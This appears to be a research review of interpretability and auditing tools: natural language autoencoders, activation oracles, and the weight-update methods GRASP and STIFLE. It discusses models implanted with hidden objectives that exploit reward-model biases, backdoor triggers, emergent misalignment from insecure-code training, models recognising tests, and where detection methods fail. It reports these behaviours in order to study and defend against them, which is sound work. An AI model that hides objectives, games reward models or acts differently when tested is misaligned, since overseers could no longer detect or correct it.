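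In these cases the tool's output already contained an adequate description, so the failure was not caused by a missing word. Confirming that evidence fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. Stronger agents may do better, and Anthropic already had more capable models than Haiku 4.5 when the benchmark came out.

### Natural language autoencoders

The white-box tools in AuditBench mostly produced noisy lists of features or words that the agent then had to interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which describes a method that itself generates the interpretation.

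In general, nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation, so a model usually can't be trained to explain activations from correct examples. A natural language autoencoder instead checks whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. One writes the explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from it.

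The first part, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages about the activation. The second part, the reconstructor, receives only those passages as input. It is a copy of the original model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map at the end that produces a vector the same size as the activation.

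If h is an activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from it, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

over many activations and the texts that the verbaliser writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as its input and the original activation as its target. The verbaliser affects the error only through its choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to smaller errors.

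The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. For example, if returning h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

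Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation as input and would write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the variance explained was 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training, which penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial style, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

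The method requires a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Odd replies in Russian

Anthropic used these autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because references to Russian appeared in the explanations for earlier tokens, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

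Researchers examined five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. The model seemed to keep treating the user's real language as something other than English. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found data that matched.

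This is the best example so far of a machine-written explanation leading to the source of an unintended behaviour. The researchers could also inspect the data themselves, so they did not have to trust the explanation.

They might have found the source without it, though. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the language switching and asked for five possible causes. Malformed training data was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and six of ten by Opus 4.5. The people who wrote the description knew the answer, which may have influenced what they wrote. But asking a model to guess requires far fewer resources than training an autoencoder, and is probably worth trying first.

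### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an auditing agent, which had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Like the Llama model in the Diff Mining tests, this version had hidden beliefs about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. It had learned of these biases from invented documents about an Oxford study, and it exploited them in its answers. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list a few odd habits.

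Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included unnecessary chocolate, and found explanations that described the addition as exploiting a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

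The advantage disappeared when agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents. A search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced the crucial references to reward models, but one trained two thirds of the way through did not. Earlier research had shown where to look, and an investigator with an unexplained fault would not have that help. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which seems fair but probably favoured the new tool.

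The method can also help compare models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The fine-tuned models concealed a secret word, and the resulting text revealed the word for most of them.

There is also evidence that explanations can contain information a model has but fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text.

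### Confabulated explanations

The explanations often contain confabulations, fluent but false details. For a text about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise people to read for themes and confirm any conclusion by other means.

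The share of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly flat with more training. Training might have been expected to reduce it, because deleting false claims hurt the reconstruction less than deleting true ones. Bazzani and Mossing did reduce it by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged.

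All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text. A developer whose model has an unexplained fault wants to know what the model is doing with the text, and false claims about that are much harder to catch.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective gives little reason to expect such claims to be true, because an explanation can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to rebuild the activation. If so, the statement about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and replacing it with a false one about the reader's social class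 would lower the score little, if at all.

A small experiment in Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument. It tested explanations with one autoencoder's reconstructor. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation more closely when given that activation's explanation than when given one from another conversation. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the true version gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Anyone could check these claims against the conversation, so the method might do worse on claims about the model's processing.

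### Steering with an edited explanation

Researchers can test an explanation more directly by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They run the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, subtract one vector from the other, and steer the model with the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it had planned to. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and so on in the explanation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, though some new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

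Adding a vector that represents "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit included no particular number.

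Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but they point out that the same edit would work whether the activation represented a belief about rewards, an instruction from the prompt or a tendency towards one kind of answer. The effect was also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the setting on Anthropic's public service.

### Activation oracles

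An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it does so to answer an investigator's question, such as whether the model thinks it is taking a test. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers, on classification tasks, and on predicting the text around an activation. An oracle is convenient for checking a suspicion, but the investigator has to form the suspicion first. It is hard to think of a question that would have revealed Opus 4.6's fixation on Russian to someone who did not already suspect it.

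The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can make a plausible guess without reading much from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by about 10%. They consider an oracle's inventions harder to spot than an autoencoder's, because the oracle can build them around the question.

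Oracles are also difficult to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer as any reader of that text would. If so, a correct answer reveals little about the model's processing. A wrong answer is ambiguous too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that an activation may represent a concept the oracle can't put into words.

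### Predicting what happens when the input changes

Karvonen and colleagues proposed a stricter test in August 2026. A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

The researchers first needed real behaviours with known triggers, so they built an auditing agent to find them. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, mostly from real users, and has Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviours. The agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers to each version.

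In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code. The call randomNum(10, 2) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had been relying on the names instead of the arithmetic.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the correct answers were clear. In some runs, Opus could also query a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

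None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model. With more or fewer consultations allowed, or more or fewer tokens read, the AUROC ranged from 0.012 below to 0.004 above its value from reading the transcript alone. The tools sometimes improved individual predictions, but about as often they missed the relevant information or were misleading.

The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing suspect this too, because better training barely improved their autoencoder's ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

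These results are consistent with the successes on implanted behaviours. A reference to reward models in an explanation of an omelette recipe stands out because nothing in the conversation accounts for it. But the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the word "max", and a tool that mentions it adds nothing to what the transcript already shows.

The agent that edited prompts was the more successful investigator in this study. It often produced a usable label for a trigger without access to the model's internals, and each investigation cost about one to two dollars. The label does not explain why the trigger works or where in training the behaviour came from.

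The researchers also left many behaviours out of the main test because their causes were too vague. In some stories, for example, small changes to the prompt switched the main character's name from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues did not expect anyone to predict such effects from a property that people can currently put into words. The tools were no more useful when the researchers put these cases back.

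### Explanations limited to human concepts

Every tool that reports in ordinary language will describe a cause in human concepts, even if none of them fits. The AuditBench agent has to submit ten guesses even if it has found very little. A natural language autoencoder writes four or five passages for any activation, and the text is equally fluent whether it describes the activation well or is only the closest description that human words allow.

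The researchers had to impose human language on the autoencoder because reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the verbaliser came to produce gibberish while the variance explained continued to rise. The autoencoder's two parts were apparently developing a code that represented the activations well but that no person could read.

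The summaries and the style penalty seem to prevent this. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. That makes the explanations readable, but a concept that has no word can be conveyed only by describing it with other concepts, and the description may not fit in the 500 tokens available.

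When the variance explained is 0.6 to 0.8, between a fifth and two fifths of the variation in activations is lost in the translation into text and back. Much of this is probably mundane, such as the exact wording of a long passage. Some of it may be information that the autoencoder has not yet learned to express. Bazzani and Mossing found that their autoencoder got better at revealing a secret word for most of its training, which suggests that it could have improved further.

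Other information disappears because it contributes little to the reconstruction. The autoencoder's explanations at first became more useful for identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer. With further training, they became less useful for both, even as the reconstruction kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to verbalise some of what it represents. For example, a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it. Concepts that people lack would presumably also be in the unexplained part, but a low score is not evidence of such concepts, because more ordinary omissions lower the score too.

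A high score would not be very reassuring either. The score measures how much of the variance in activations across ordinary text an explanation accounts for, but a fault may depend on a direction that hardly varies until a rare trigger appears. If that direction accounted for 0.1% of the variance, an explanation could omit it and still score 0.999.

A developer could test whether the unexplained part matters by replacing the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs. If the fault persists, the text probably contains enough information to produce it, though the model may produce the same behaviour in another way. If the fault disappears while the model's other abilities survive, something in the unexplained part was probably necessary for the fault. That part is a vector, h − AR(z), so the developer could steer with it or delete it without being able to name it.

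### When a wrong label still works

A mistaken explanation can still lead to a successful repair, because the repair acts on activations or training data, not on the words that describe them. Suppose a fault involves the activation for "sorry" and "unfortunately", and its label wrongly mentions the reader's social class. If the label still leads the developer to the corresponding direction, deleting that direction has the same effect as it would under a correct label.

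When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had identified the user as a Russian speaker. That may be a poor description of what the model computed, but the mismatched prompts and replies were plainly faulty on inspection, so it made sense to correct them either way.

Anthropic's measurements of whether a model recognises a test are similar. The researchers found signs of recognition in the explanations for more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. The signs generally became rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave in the same way. Developers can use the measurement to make tests more realistic under either interpretation, but they need to know which is right to tell whether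 the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

A wrong label does harm when someone uses it to pick out new cases. A filter for text about social class would leave the apologetic examples in the training data, and tests about social class would show no fault even if the repair had failed. In AuditBench, a developer who believed the agents' reports of sycophancy might train the peppy model not to flatter people, confirm that it no longer did, and release it without fixing its growing enthusiasm.

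More detailed explanations can make this worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of an edit. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

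## Removing an unlabelled direction from a model's weights

When a repair deletes a direction, a label only helps to choose which direction to delete. Two methods from 2026, developed by the same four researchers, use a statistical property to choose it instead. Both start from the weight update, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. GRASP, from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, finds the largest component of the update from one dataset and stops the model from learning it. STIFLE, from Egan and colleagues, compares the updates from several datasets and removes the component that is most consistent across them.

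### The largest component of an update

GRASP targets side effects of fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment. GPT-4o wrote the insecure code that causes this effect, under instructions to hide the security holes as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore contains both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (someone with bad intentions). Because the two always occur together, the data gives no signal for learning one without the other.

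The persona is the same in every example, but the task varies. One example has a flaw in a database query, and another has a password written into the code. Suppose there are 100 examples, divided equally among ten coding skills. Each example pushes the weights by 1 unit in the persona's direction and by 2 units in the direction of its skill, and all these directions are at right angles to each other. The persona's total is then 100, while each skill's total is only 20. The persona is the largest component of the update, even though each example pushed twice as far towards its skill.

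To find this component, GRASP uses singular value decomposition, which splits a weight update ΔW into a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps one direction in the layer's input, v, to one direction in its output, u, with strength σ. The terms run from strongest to weakest. In the example, σ₁ is 100 and the next ten values are each 20. GRASP uses only u₁ and v₁.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this finds the unwanted factor under three assumptions:

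- The factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, with only the strength varying.
- The task is complex enough that its average push is spread fairly evenly over many directions.
- The factor's average push is much stronger than the task's, and much stronger than the random variation left after averaging over the examples.

The argument for the last assumption is that training changes a model most where it predicts the data poorly. A pretrained model can already write code, but its pretraining gives it no basis for predicting that every piece of code will come from someone hiding bad intentions.

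If u_S and v_S are the factor's true directions, the theorem states that

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − noise

The left side is 1 if GRASP finds both directions exactly and 0 if either is at right angles to the true one. On the right, ᾱ is the factor's average strength per example, ‖μ‖ is the size of the average task push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the term before it doesn't.

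The proof compares the top pair of directions, u₁ and v₁, with the true pair. The top pair gives the largest possible value of uᵀΔWv, so its value is at least as large as the true pair's. The task and the noise can add only a limited amount to any pair's value, so the top pair must be close to the true one.

In the example, ᾱ is 1, ‖μ‖ is about 0.63 and r is 10, which gives a bound of 0.6 before noise. This bound is conservative, since GRASP would find the persona exactly.

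The argument from surprise is less secure than the mathematics, because a useful lesson can be surprising too. If a developer fine-tunes a model to answer in an unfamiliar format, that format could easily be the largest component. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also support the argument with the finding that training on insecure code caused no broad misalignment when users had requested the code for teaching. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 trained on that teaching data does act misaligned when test questions contain cues from the training prompts.

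### Blocking new reliance without deleting the factor

GRASP requires two rounds of fine-tuning. A developer first fine-tunes the model normally, extracts u and v from the update to each weight matrix, and discards the rest of that run. The developer then starts again from the original model. At every training step of the second run, GRASP replaces each matrix's gradient g with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

The product ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ = uᵀgv measures how much of the gradient would strengthen the response to v along u, and the formula subtracts that part.

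GRASP intervenes much less than Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which deletes u from the model's activations. Suppose a layer has a 2 by 2 pretrained weight matrix with rows (4, 1) and (0, 2), and u and v are both (1, 0). Then uvᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If a gradient has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), GRASP changes them to (0, 1) and (2, 3). The top left weight keeps its pretrained value of 4, and the other three weights train normally. Deleting u from the layer's output would make the layer behave as if the whole top row, including its pretrained values, were zero.

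Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider deletion too aggressive because the factor may have legitimate uses. A novelist might want a convincing villain, for example, and a model with no representation of malice would struggle to write one. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the link between malice and everything else, so it can't repair a fault that the model had before fine-tuning.

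A second theorem bounds the harm to the task. If the assumptions hold, blocking u and v removes almost all of the unwanted push and at most about 1/√r of the task's push, where r is the number of directions the task is spread over. With 100 directions, the task loses at most about a tenth of its push.

The theory assumes that each weight change is proportional to the gradient. In practice, developers mostly use an optimiser called AdamW, which rescales gradients using a running record of earlier ones, so some of the blocked component can return. In the researchers' measurements across the 196 weight matrices of a small model, this component averaged 0.718 of an update's size after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP, so little of it returned.

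### Three experiments with GRASP

The main experiment, which also produced the earlier comparison with CAFT, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, or 59.1% if incoherent answers are included. After GRASP, both figures were 0.0%, and the model scored 92.3 on the insecure-code task, 98% of its score after ordinary fine-tuning.

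The 98% slightly overstates GRASP's performance, because that run made three passes through the data and the ordinary run made about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2, between the scores of the two versions of CAFT. Misalignment was already 0.0% at that point, lower than with either version. GRASP used no labels, yet misalignment stayed at zero on the third pass. When the researchers blocked a labelled direction in the same way, misalignment returned on the second pass.

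The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that misalignment rates from this small set depend on the choice of questions, the judge and the thresholds. It also finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A score of 0.0% is therefore strong evidence about those eight questions, but not about all the ways the model might misbehave.

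The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model. One trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice, and the other on 3,407 financial posts from the forum site Reddit. The researchers had selected the posts so that 70% were politically right-leaning and the rest neutral. They compared GRASP with two ways of deleting its unlabelled direction from activations, either during training, as in CAFT, or only when the model runs:

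| Method | Medical: misaligned answers | Medical: task score (0–5) | Political: right-leaning score | Political: financial content (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Deletion during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Deletion when the model runs | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

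In the medical experiment, GRASP reduced misalignment about fivefold without lowering the task score. Deletion while the model runs reduced misalignment slightly more but lowered the task score. It also led the model to refuse 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP. Deletion during training had the best task score but only halved misalignment. Unlike GRASP, both deletion methods needed a small labelled set to choose which layers to alter.

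The task score here measures how faithfully the model gives bad medical advice, because that is what the data trained it to do. A model that still misleads patients but behaves well elsewhere therefore counts as a success. The experiment shows that GRASP can separate a narrow trained behaviour from a broad side effect, but a developer who wants to remove the narrow behaviour would need a different method.

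The political experiment is the most realistic because people wrote the training text. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the model politically to the right on unrelated topics such as healthcare and gun control. When asked about the proper role of government, the model wrote that "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism". GRASP cut the shift by more than half, from 0.137 to 0.061.

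Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also point out that GRASP produced better financial content than ordinary fine-tuning. But the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning on Reddit made the financial advice worse, and GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether GRASP preserves a useful skill, because fine-tuning taught the model no new skill by this measure.

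### When the largest component is something else

GRASP depends on the unwanted factor being the largest component of the update. In the two small models, the largest component accounted for 60.2% and 63.4% of the update's squared size on average, and was 2.3 and 2.8 times as strong as the next largest. This fits the theory, but Gilligan-Lee and colleagues do not report the same figures for a harmless dataset, where the largest component might stand out just as much.

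Reinforcement learning gives the clearest reason for caution. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) decomposed the updates of models that had learned to reason better through reinforcement learning. Adding only the largest component, rescaled, to the original model recovered more than 99% of the improvement on average. On such an update, GRASP would block the skill that the developer wanted. The model might relearn it through other components, since Cai and colleagues found that several of those also help, but nobody has tested this.

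They did not find the same concentration after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples. All of GRASP's tests used supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI's goblin habit began with a reward in reinforcement learning. GRASP might have been a poor choice there even if OpenAI had tried it early.

How a model learned a behaviour also matters within supervised training. For the implanted-behaviour models from AuditBench, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that keeping only the largest component of each weight update helped to expose behaviours learned from invented documents. It helped little with behaviours learned from example conversations, which were also the hardest for the auditing agents.

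The relevant direction can also rank below the first. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitored activations along the top 20 output directions of each weight update and flagged 93% to 100% of inputs that triggered a backdoor. In one model, the direction that cleanly separated triggered inputs from normal ones was the 12th, so a method that used only the first would have missed it.

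A large weight change does not always have a large effect on behaviour. *ReQOR* (2026) studies backdoors that appear only after a developer compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. In one test, correcting the largest component of the difference between the original and compressed weights still left an average attack success rate of 63.78%, while correcting a single direction based on how that difference affected the model's processing reduced the rate to 0.00%. The difference consists of rounding errors, so the comparison with fine-tuning is loose.

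Some unwanted factors might need more than one direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to factors with k directions, provided the weakest is stronger than the task and the noise. They suggest choosing k by looking for a large drop between consecutive singular values that appears at the same place in many weight matrices. If there is no such drop, they advise against relying on the theorem.

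They also cite earlier research in which different misaligned models shared a single direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sharing is limited. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. This is less of a problem for GRASP than for methods that reuse a known direction, because GRASP extracts a new one from each dataset.

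Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer inspect the top directions and judge whether they represent something worth removing. One way is to list the words that a direction makes more likely. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this for models with backdoors, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the top ten. But some apparent clues also appeared in harmless models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Inspection also requires the developer to recognise the fault, which brings back the need for a label.

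### The most consistent component across datasets

Subliminal learning calls for a different approach. A preference for owls is only a small part of what a student model learns from its teacher, so the largest component is more likely to be a general ability. Egan and colleagues instead rely on the trait being constant. A teacher that loves owls should leave the same trace in everything it writes, whereas its number sequences and news summaries require different abilities.

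STIFLE requires several datasets from one teacher. A developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each, which gives a weight update Δ_j for dataset j. Let Δ̄ be the average update and S the scatter matrix, which records how much the updates vary around that average in each direction and how the directions vary together. The estimate of the trait is

S⁻¹Δ̄

scaled to length 1. Applying S⁻¹ reduces directions in which the datasets disagree, much as Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which trusted activations vary.

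Suppose there are four datasets, and that only two directions matter, one for the trait and one for a capability. The loadings, which measure how far each update extends along a direction, are:

| Direction | Loadings in the four updates | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Capability | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The average update is (1, 4), which points mostly toward the capability. Here the two sets of loadings are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. The result is (100, 0.8), which points almost entirely toward the trait.

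The theorem behind STIFLE also has three assumptions:

- The trait's loading is positive in every update and far more consistent than any capability's.
- The trait's loading doesn't rise and fall with any capability's, which should be true if the tasks don't require the trait.
- The parts of the updates that are specific to one dataset cancel out on average.

To measure inconsistency, Egan and colleagues divide a direction's variance by the square of its mean. This gives ρ = 0.01 for the trait in the example and 0.3125 for the capability. If the average update contains at least as much capability as trait, the theorem limits the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait to approximately

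(ρ of the trait / ρ of the capability)²

In the example, the limit is about 0.1% and the actual share is under 0.01%. For the plain average, the share is 94%.

Real updates are harder to work with because they have far more dimensions than there are datasets. The experiments used nine updates of about 20 million numbers each. Nine updates can vary in at most eight directions, so S has no inverse. The researchers make it invertible by adding a small constant λ to its diagonal.

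The choice of λ matters because, with only nine updates, some direction almost always has exactly the same non-zero loading in all of them, whether or not there is a trait. A very small λ pushes the estimate towards that direction, and a very large one returns the plain average. Egan and colleagues do not report the value they used. Their theorem avoids the problem because it is restricted to the trait and capability directions.

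A constant component isn't necessarily a trait either. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one small model and ranked every token by how strongly each weight update acted on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78, apparently because fine-tuning tends to amplify directions that the base model already favours. STIFLE could misidentify such a direction as something the teacher passed on.

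### Ten tasks and nine animals

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine favourite animals. For each animal, a teacher model prompted to love it produced data for ten tasks. Three tasks were number sequences, code and mathematics problems. Five asked the teacher to continue lists of colours, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other two were common-sense questions and news summaries.

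The researchers removed obvious references to the animal, then used GPT-4.1 to look for subtle ones. This second filter was necessary because the teacher model with a preference for lions often included Lionel, Leo and Leon in its lists of names. Lionel alone made up 7.9% of the names before filtering.

They then trained a LoRA adapter on up to 10,000 examples from each dataset. Every task transmitted at least some of the animal preferences, but the strength varied widely. Lists of names transmitted all nine strongly, while news summaries made one student choose whales nearly 100% of the time but had no effect for giraffes. These results measure what the students said, not how far their weights moved, so they don't contradict the assumption that the trait's loading is constant, though they make it look optimistic.

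To test the method, the researchers estimated the trait's direction from nine tasks and removed it from the adapter for the tenth. If Δ is the tenth update and û the estimated direction, the new weights are

original weights + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and setting α = 1 removes the whole component along û. As α rose from 0 to 1, the student's preference for the animal fell. In every reported case, some value of α in that range removed the preference while preserving task performance. Because the tenth adapter was not used to estimate the direction, this is good evidence that the direction contains the trait and is not just a quirk of the nine updates.

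The evidence on performance is weaker. For lists and number sequences, the researchers measured performance only by whether the model's answers followed the required format, and they had no suitable measure for code. They also don't compare STIFLE with simply removing the average update, so the experiments don't show how much dividing by the scatter helps. All the adapters had rank 8, and Nief and colleagues have shown that subliminal learning depends strongly on LoRA settings, so the results may not hold at other ranks.

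### Amplifying a direction to see what it does

STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher had no trait to pass on. Egan and colleagues therefore treat the direction as something to investigate, and suggest exaggerating it until its effect becomes obvious.

When α is at most about 1, the edit removes the trait and the model works normally. Between about 1 and 5, the preference for the animal returns and performance on the task drops sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the model mentions the animal nearly everywhere, including when someone asks for its least favourite animal or the capital of France. Beyond that, its answers become incoherent.

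An investigator who had never thought of owls would notice them in an answer about the capital of France. This is an advantage over activation oracles and most other tests, because the investigator doesn't have to ask about the right subject.

It is odd, though, that owls return at all. At α = 5, the component along û is −4 times its original value, so the edit has both reversed and enlarged the trait. One might expect a reversed preference for owls to make the model dislike them or stop mentioning them. The direction may have more to do with how readily the model mentions owls than with whether it likes them.

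Amplifying the difference between two models to reveal a behaviour is an older idea than STIFLE. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* amplifies the whole difference, so that a behaviour too rare to find by ordinary testing becomes common. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that steering with the change in a student's activations can also reveal its trait. STIFLE adds a way to choose which part of the difference to amplify.

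After amplification, a developer must still decide how much of the direction to remove. The recommended procedure is to identify the trait from the amplified answers, write a test for it, and choose the smallest removal strength, α, at which the test no longer detects it. Choosing α this way requires a label, even though STIFLE finds the direction without one. A developer who can't describe what amplification revealed could still remove the whole component by setting α to 1, then check that the model performs its tasks, but this risks removing more than necessary.

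### Behaviours that appear only under rare conditions

Both papers argue that their methods fail mainly where failure does little harm. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call it "a feature, not a bug" that their theorem guarantees nothing when their assumptions don't hold. Egan and colleagues argue that if a trait varies too much between datasets for STIFLE to find, the student won't acquire it reliably enough for it to be dangerous. Faults that appear only under rare conditions are a good test of both claims.

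GRASP can fail when only some of the training data is bad. In the earlier example, 100 examples pushed the persona's total to 100 and each of ten skills to 20. If only 20 of the examples carry the persona, its total is also 20, the same as each skill's. If only 5 do, its total is lower than every skill's. Every update still has a largest component, so GRASP blocks that one, which may be a useful skill, and the persona remains.

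The remaining persona can still be harmful, as Dubiński and colleagues found by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When the mix was 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. But 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a line of code. The rate for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

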